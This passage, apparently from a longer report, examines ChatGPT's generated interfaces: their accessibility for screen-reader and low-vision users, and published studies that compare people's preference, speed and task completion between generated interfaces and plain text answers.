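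Because OpenAI uses ready-made components, its developers could label a slider properly and make it work from the keyboard once, and every answer that contains the slider would benefit. But the model writes the names of the controls and decides their order, and a game or an unusual diagram may need code that no one has checked with a screen reader. Answers that grow as the model writes them are also difficult, because the software has to announce new parts without interrupting the part the user is listening to.

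People with low vision have somewhat more help. They can increase the contrast in ChatGPT, although the phone and macOS apps may lack this control, and they can enlarge the page with their browser's zoom. Zooming works well for paragraphs, which wrap onto more lines as the text grows, but in a side-by-side comparison of five phone contracts, some of the columns may no longer fit on the screen.

A blind user could ask ChatGPT for a text version of any answer, but would first have to realize that the screen reader had skipped a chart or button. The "Layout and visuals" setting reduces the risk of missing content but doesn't remove it, so blind users would still have a practical need for a true text-only mode.

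## Measured comparisons of generated interfaces and text answers

Most reviewers and users saw only one version of an answer, so their accounts can't show how often people prefer an interface to text. Measuring that requires a test in which people see both answers to the same question. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published one for Intelligent UI, but researchers have run such tests on other systems with earlier models. Participants mostly preferred the interfaces, by a wide margin on questions the researchers had collected and by a much narrower margin on participants' own questions. Results were more mixed in a few smaller studies that measured whether people finished a task or how long it took.

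### OpenAI's internal results

In OpenAI's internal evaluations, GPT-6 improved on some everyday tasks and on questions that need a web search, according to *GPT-6向免费用户开放，ChatGPT新增交互界面* (2026), a report by the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng. This result concerns the models' answers rather than how they are displayed. If GPT-6 finds a more recent price than its predecessor did, the reader benefits whether the price appears in a sentence or a chart.

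OpenAI reported a 44% shorter wait for search questions, but this doesn't measure the effect of generated interfaces, because GPT-6 could start its replies sooner even if every answer were plain text.

OpenAI evaluated layout, visual presentation and interaction when it trained the models. A company can use such scores to compare how well two versions of a model arrange a page, but not to find out whether the reader would have preferred a short text answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety report for the two models, covers subjects such as health questions, hallucinations and attempts to bypass the safety rules. The hallucination tests are partly relevant to interfaces, since a chart of invented figures is wrong however well the model draws it, but a model can get all its facts right and still connect a slider to the wrong formula.

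OpenAI could fairly easily run the missing test by giving GPT-6 Sol the same question twice, with and without Intelligent UI, and asking people which answer they prefer. Because the model would be the same, any difference would come from the interface.

### How often people preferred an interface

The most lopsided results come from Google. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that answers every prompt with a complete web page. It compared these pages with a chatbot answer in markdown (simple formatting for headings, lists and tables), an unformatted text answer, the top Google search result, and a page that a freelance web developer had made for the prompt.

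The researchers drew 100 prompts at random from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and dropped eight as nonsensical or sensitive. Two raters judged each pair of results and could choose either one or "neutral". They preferred the generated page to the markdown answer in 82.8% of cases and the markdown answer in 13.9%. With only 92 prompts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, far too small to explain the gap.

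On another 100 prompts, which the researchers picked themselves, the generated page won 90.5% of the time. That figure deserves less weight because few of the prompts suit a text answer. A text answer is unlikely to be preferred for "Cute monster gallery", "Visual history of cryptography" or a colouring app for six-year-olds. One exception is "is 897 prime?", for which "No, it's 3 × 299" is a good answer.

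The freelancers' pages beat Google's generated pages by 50% to 35.3% on the LMArena prompts, with the rest neutral. This is an impressive result for the generated pages, since the freelancers typically spent three to five hours on each of theirs. However, Google had told the freelancers to avoid "walls of text" and put interactivity first, so they couldn't choose to write a short article, even if that would have served the reader best.

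Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison at Stanford and Georgia Tech for *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*. Their system used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 to plan an interface, write the code, then score and improve the result for up to five rounds. They had Claude write 100 questions on ten subjects, from data analysis to translation. Three people judged each pair of answers on seven qualities and overall, and the majority decided. The 428 participants were all regular chatbot users with at least a bachelor's degree.

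The researchers then asked 76 people to each provide five questions they would typically ask a chatbot. Each person compared an interface and a text answer for their own questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced both versions.

| Study | Questions | Text answer from | Preferred interface | Preferred text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leviathan and colleagues | 92 from LMArena | Google's Gemini | 82.8% | 13.9% |
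| Leviathan and colleagues | 100 picked by the researchers | Google's Gemini | 90.5% | 6.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 written by Claude | Claude 3.7 | 84% | 12% |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 written by Claude | GPT-4o | 69% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues | 380 from the raters themselves | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.8% | 41.1% |

The 84% for Claude probably overstates the interfaces' advantage. In 26% of its text answers, Claude had also made an artifact, a separate panel for documents, code, charts and the like. The researchers kept only the text, so if Claude had put the main part of an answer in the artifact, raters didn't see it. GPT-4o's answers, which didn't have this problem, did much better.

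Majority voting also makes a preference look stronger than it is. Suppose that each rater independently prefers the interface 70% of the time. The chance that at least two out of three prefer it is then

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.78

so a 70% preference turns into a 78% win rate. The real effect was probably smaller, because some questions suited an interface much better than others and raters tended to agree about them. Still, it may account for part of the drop from 69% to 50.8%, since each person judged their own questions alone.

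The result for people's own questions is the most relevant to everyday chatbot use and the least certain. The percentages correspond to 193 choices for the interface and 156 for text. If the choices were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in 20. But each person made five choices, so they weren't independent, and the evidence is somewhat weaker.

Some people apparently prefer interfaces in general, and others prefer text. About 30% chose the interface for at least four of their five questions, and about 18% chose text that often. If everyone had had the same 50.8% chance of choosing the interface each time, only about 20% would have chosen it that often. The same calculation for text gives only about 10%. That is an argument for a setting that lets each person choose.

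### Where text did well

Across the ten subjects in the study by Chen and colleagues, raters preferred generated interfaces to text most often for data analysis (93.8% of the time) and least often for advanced artificial intelligence and machine learning (half the time). The researchers suggest that ordinary paragraphs still work well for explaining mathematical material. Each subject had only about ten questions, so a few different votes could have changed the order of the subjects.

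Raters preferred the interface for most questions, whether detailed (80%) or under 15 words (73%). They also preferred it for 73% of general questions such as "How can I improve my public speaking?", which don't obviously call for a tool.

The comments suggest more clearly when text is enough. For a request to design a high-school mathematics curriculum, one person preferred the chatbot's answer because it "clearly and informatively illustrates the steps". Another found the interface "a somewhat complex and unfamiliar app". The researchers conclude that extra controls get in the way when someone only needs simple instructions. Their system built an interface for every question, and they propose that a future version first decide whether one is needed.

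ChatGPT already chooses between text and a generated interface, which could give Intelligent UI an advantage over both research systems. It can answer the curriculum question in text and build a dashboard for the sales data. But it could do worse than either system if it often chose the wrong format.

### How far the results apply to ChatGPT

None of these figures measures Intelligent UI. Google's system writes all the code for each page, and the one from Stanford and Georgia Tech can spend several rounds revising its work, while OpenAI's models arrange ready-made components. ChatGPT's interfaces also usually take up part of a conversation, whereas the raters saw whole web pages with room for pictures, menus and several sections.

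The models were older too. Leviathan and colleagues tried their system with several of Google's models and found large differences. On the LMArena prompts, 29% of the pages from Gemini 2.0 Flash contained errors, compared with none from Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3. The researchers also gave each model an Elo rating, the system that chess players use. For a rating gap of *d* points, the expected share of wins for the stronger side is

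1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Gemini 3 was about 83 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so people should prefer its pages to Gemini 2.5 Flash's about 62% of the time. GPT-6 may well build better interfaces than any of these models. But it should also write better text than GPT-4o did, so it's hard to predict whether people would prefer its interfaces to its text more or less often than in the studies.

### Waiting, using and checking

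Raters in Google's test didn't have to wait for the pages because the researchers had generated them in advance. Outside the test, a page could take a minute or two, or about half that if it appeared gradually. Chen and colleagues report delays of up to several minutes for their own system. Someone who wants a potato soup recipe might choose the generated page if both answers are ready, but choose the text if the page will take another two minutes. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) included the delay in its test by asking people who used a generated interface to judge whether the wait was acceptable. The delay is probably a smaller problem for ChatGPT's simple tools, since Pathak's bill splitter appeared within a couple of seconds.

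It also matters whether people use an interface or only look at it. Raters in the Stanford and Georgia Tech study could try the pages, but the researchers asked them which page was better and didn't measure whether they completed anything with it. Leviathan and colleagues don't report how much their raters used the controls. Pathak's coffee guide was an attractive page with a timer that didn't work, but someone would have had to press the button to find that out.

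Neither preference study had raters check the facts or formulas. Google instructed the model to search the web for facts about people, places and current events, which should prevent some mistakes but doesn't show how accurate the results were. The error rates for the Gemini models don't show this either, because a page can load without an error and still give the wrong year for the invention of the pendulum clock.

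A good layout may make mistakes harder to notice. Of the comments Chen and colleagues collected about credibility and professionalism, 86.5% favoured the generated interface. For the question "How do I conduct market research?", the two answers had similar content, but people described the interface as more professional and its advice as sounder. The researchers warn that polished presentation can make people too confident in an answer that contains false information. Digital Matters gave offices much the same warning about ChatGPT's tools.

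Interactive tools can also answer a different question from the one the user asked. A shop owner might ask, "What price do I need to reach $10,000 in sales?" and get a slider that shows how sales change with the price. The arithmetic could be correct, but the owner would have to find the answer by trial and error. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) uses a set of 405 questions to examine failures in what-if tools. When a model goes straight from the question to finished code, no one can check how it interpreted the question before the tool is built. The paper therefore proposes that the model first write a short specification that a person can inspect.

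A model that builds a good calculator may break it when the user asks for another field, so follow-up requests need separate tests. The comparisons by Google and by Stanford and Georgia Tech cover single answers, whereas *EvoGenUI-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for interfaces that a model develops over several turns.

### Speed, finished tasks and learning

People can prefer an answer that takes them longer to use. A page about whether 897 is prime might have a colourful factor tree and a box for testing other numbers. In a side-by-side test, many people would choose that page over one line of text, even though the line would be faster for someone who only needed to know whether 897 is prime.

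Raters favoured the generated interfaces less strongly on efficiency than in their overall choices. They preferred Chen and colleagues' interfaces to GPT-4o's text by 80% to 13% on visual appeal, but by only 54% to 41% on efficiency. The efficiency ratings were opinions about how quickly someone could complete the task, which nobody timed.

*When Interfaces Speak* comes closer to measuring the effort. People completed routine tasks, such as changing a reservation, either in text or through a generated interface. Both versions had the same options and information, so only the presentation differed. Over 300 interactions in each group, people needed an average of 3.4 exchanges with text and 1.2 with an interface.

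The likely reason is that a form can ask for several things at once. To move a restaurant booking, a chatbot might ask for the new date, then the time, then the number of guests, while a form collects all three in one exchange. But one exchange with a form can take longer than one short message, so people didn't necessarily finish almost three times as fast. A chatbot could also reduce the number of exchanges by asking for everything in its first message.

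*TaskArtisan* (2026) timed people analysing data with either generated widgets or an ordinary AI chat. With the widgets, 10 out of 12 people completed every step, compared with 7 out of 12 in the chat, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average total time was 25.3 minutes with the widgets and 21.9 in the chat, which was not a statistically significant difference. At least one participant used a version of the chat that could make interactive charts, so the comparison wasn't purely with text.

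The times for separate steps are more informative. People spent longer setting up the analysis with the widgets, then significantly less time when they had to repeat it. Generated tools may therefore save time only if people use them again. That would be a problem for Intelligent UI, because the reviewers found it weakest in repeated use. Someone who has to rebuild a budget tool every month spends the extra setup time again each month.

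*Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) reports a clearer gain in speed from a different kind of system, DOMSteer, which helps people use complicated software by changing its existing interface while they work. People using DOMSteer took an average of 181.7 seconds per task, about 25% less than the 241.5 seconds they took with a chat assistant. They also got 100% of tasks right, compared with 91.7% with the chat assistant, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Because DOMSteer changes a program that people already have open, the time saved is weak evidence about interfaces that ChatGPT creates from scratch to answer questions.

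*Software as Content* (2026) summarizes a user study in which generated interfaces reduced mental effort and saved time, but could make people less effective when the interface offered too few options. For example, if ChatGPT asks what kind of holiday someone wants and shows buttons for "beach", "city" and "mountains", a person who wants to visit an aunt in a small town may tap the closest option, whereas in a text conversation they would probably mention the aunt.

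Research on older software also gives little reason to expect one format to be better for every task. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) reviews comparisons of chat with graphical interfaces. Most of these comparisons predate the current AI models. Chat took less effort to learn but didn't consistently do better across different kinds of task.

Learning is harder to judge from preferences than speed is. One of Google's examples is a request to teach a five-year-old arithmetic and binary numbers through basketball. The model made a set of games with animated monsters, a running score and confetti for correct answers. An adult could reasonably prefer this to a page of text that a five-year-old can't read, but that preference doesn't show that the child learns to add, since the child might just tap answers until one is correct. A test of learning would give the same sums on paper, a week later, to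 children who had played the games and children whose parents had taught them from a text answer.
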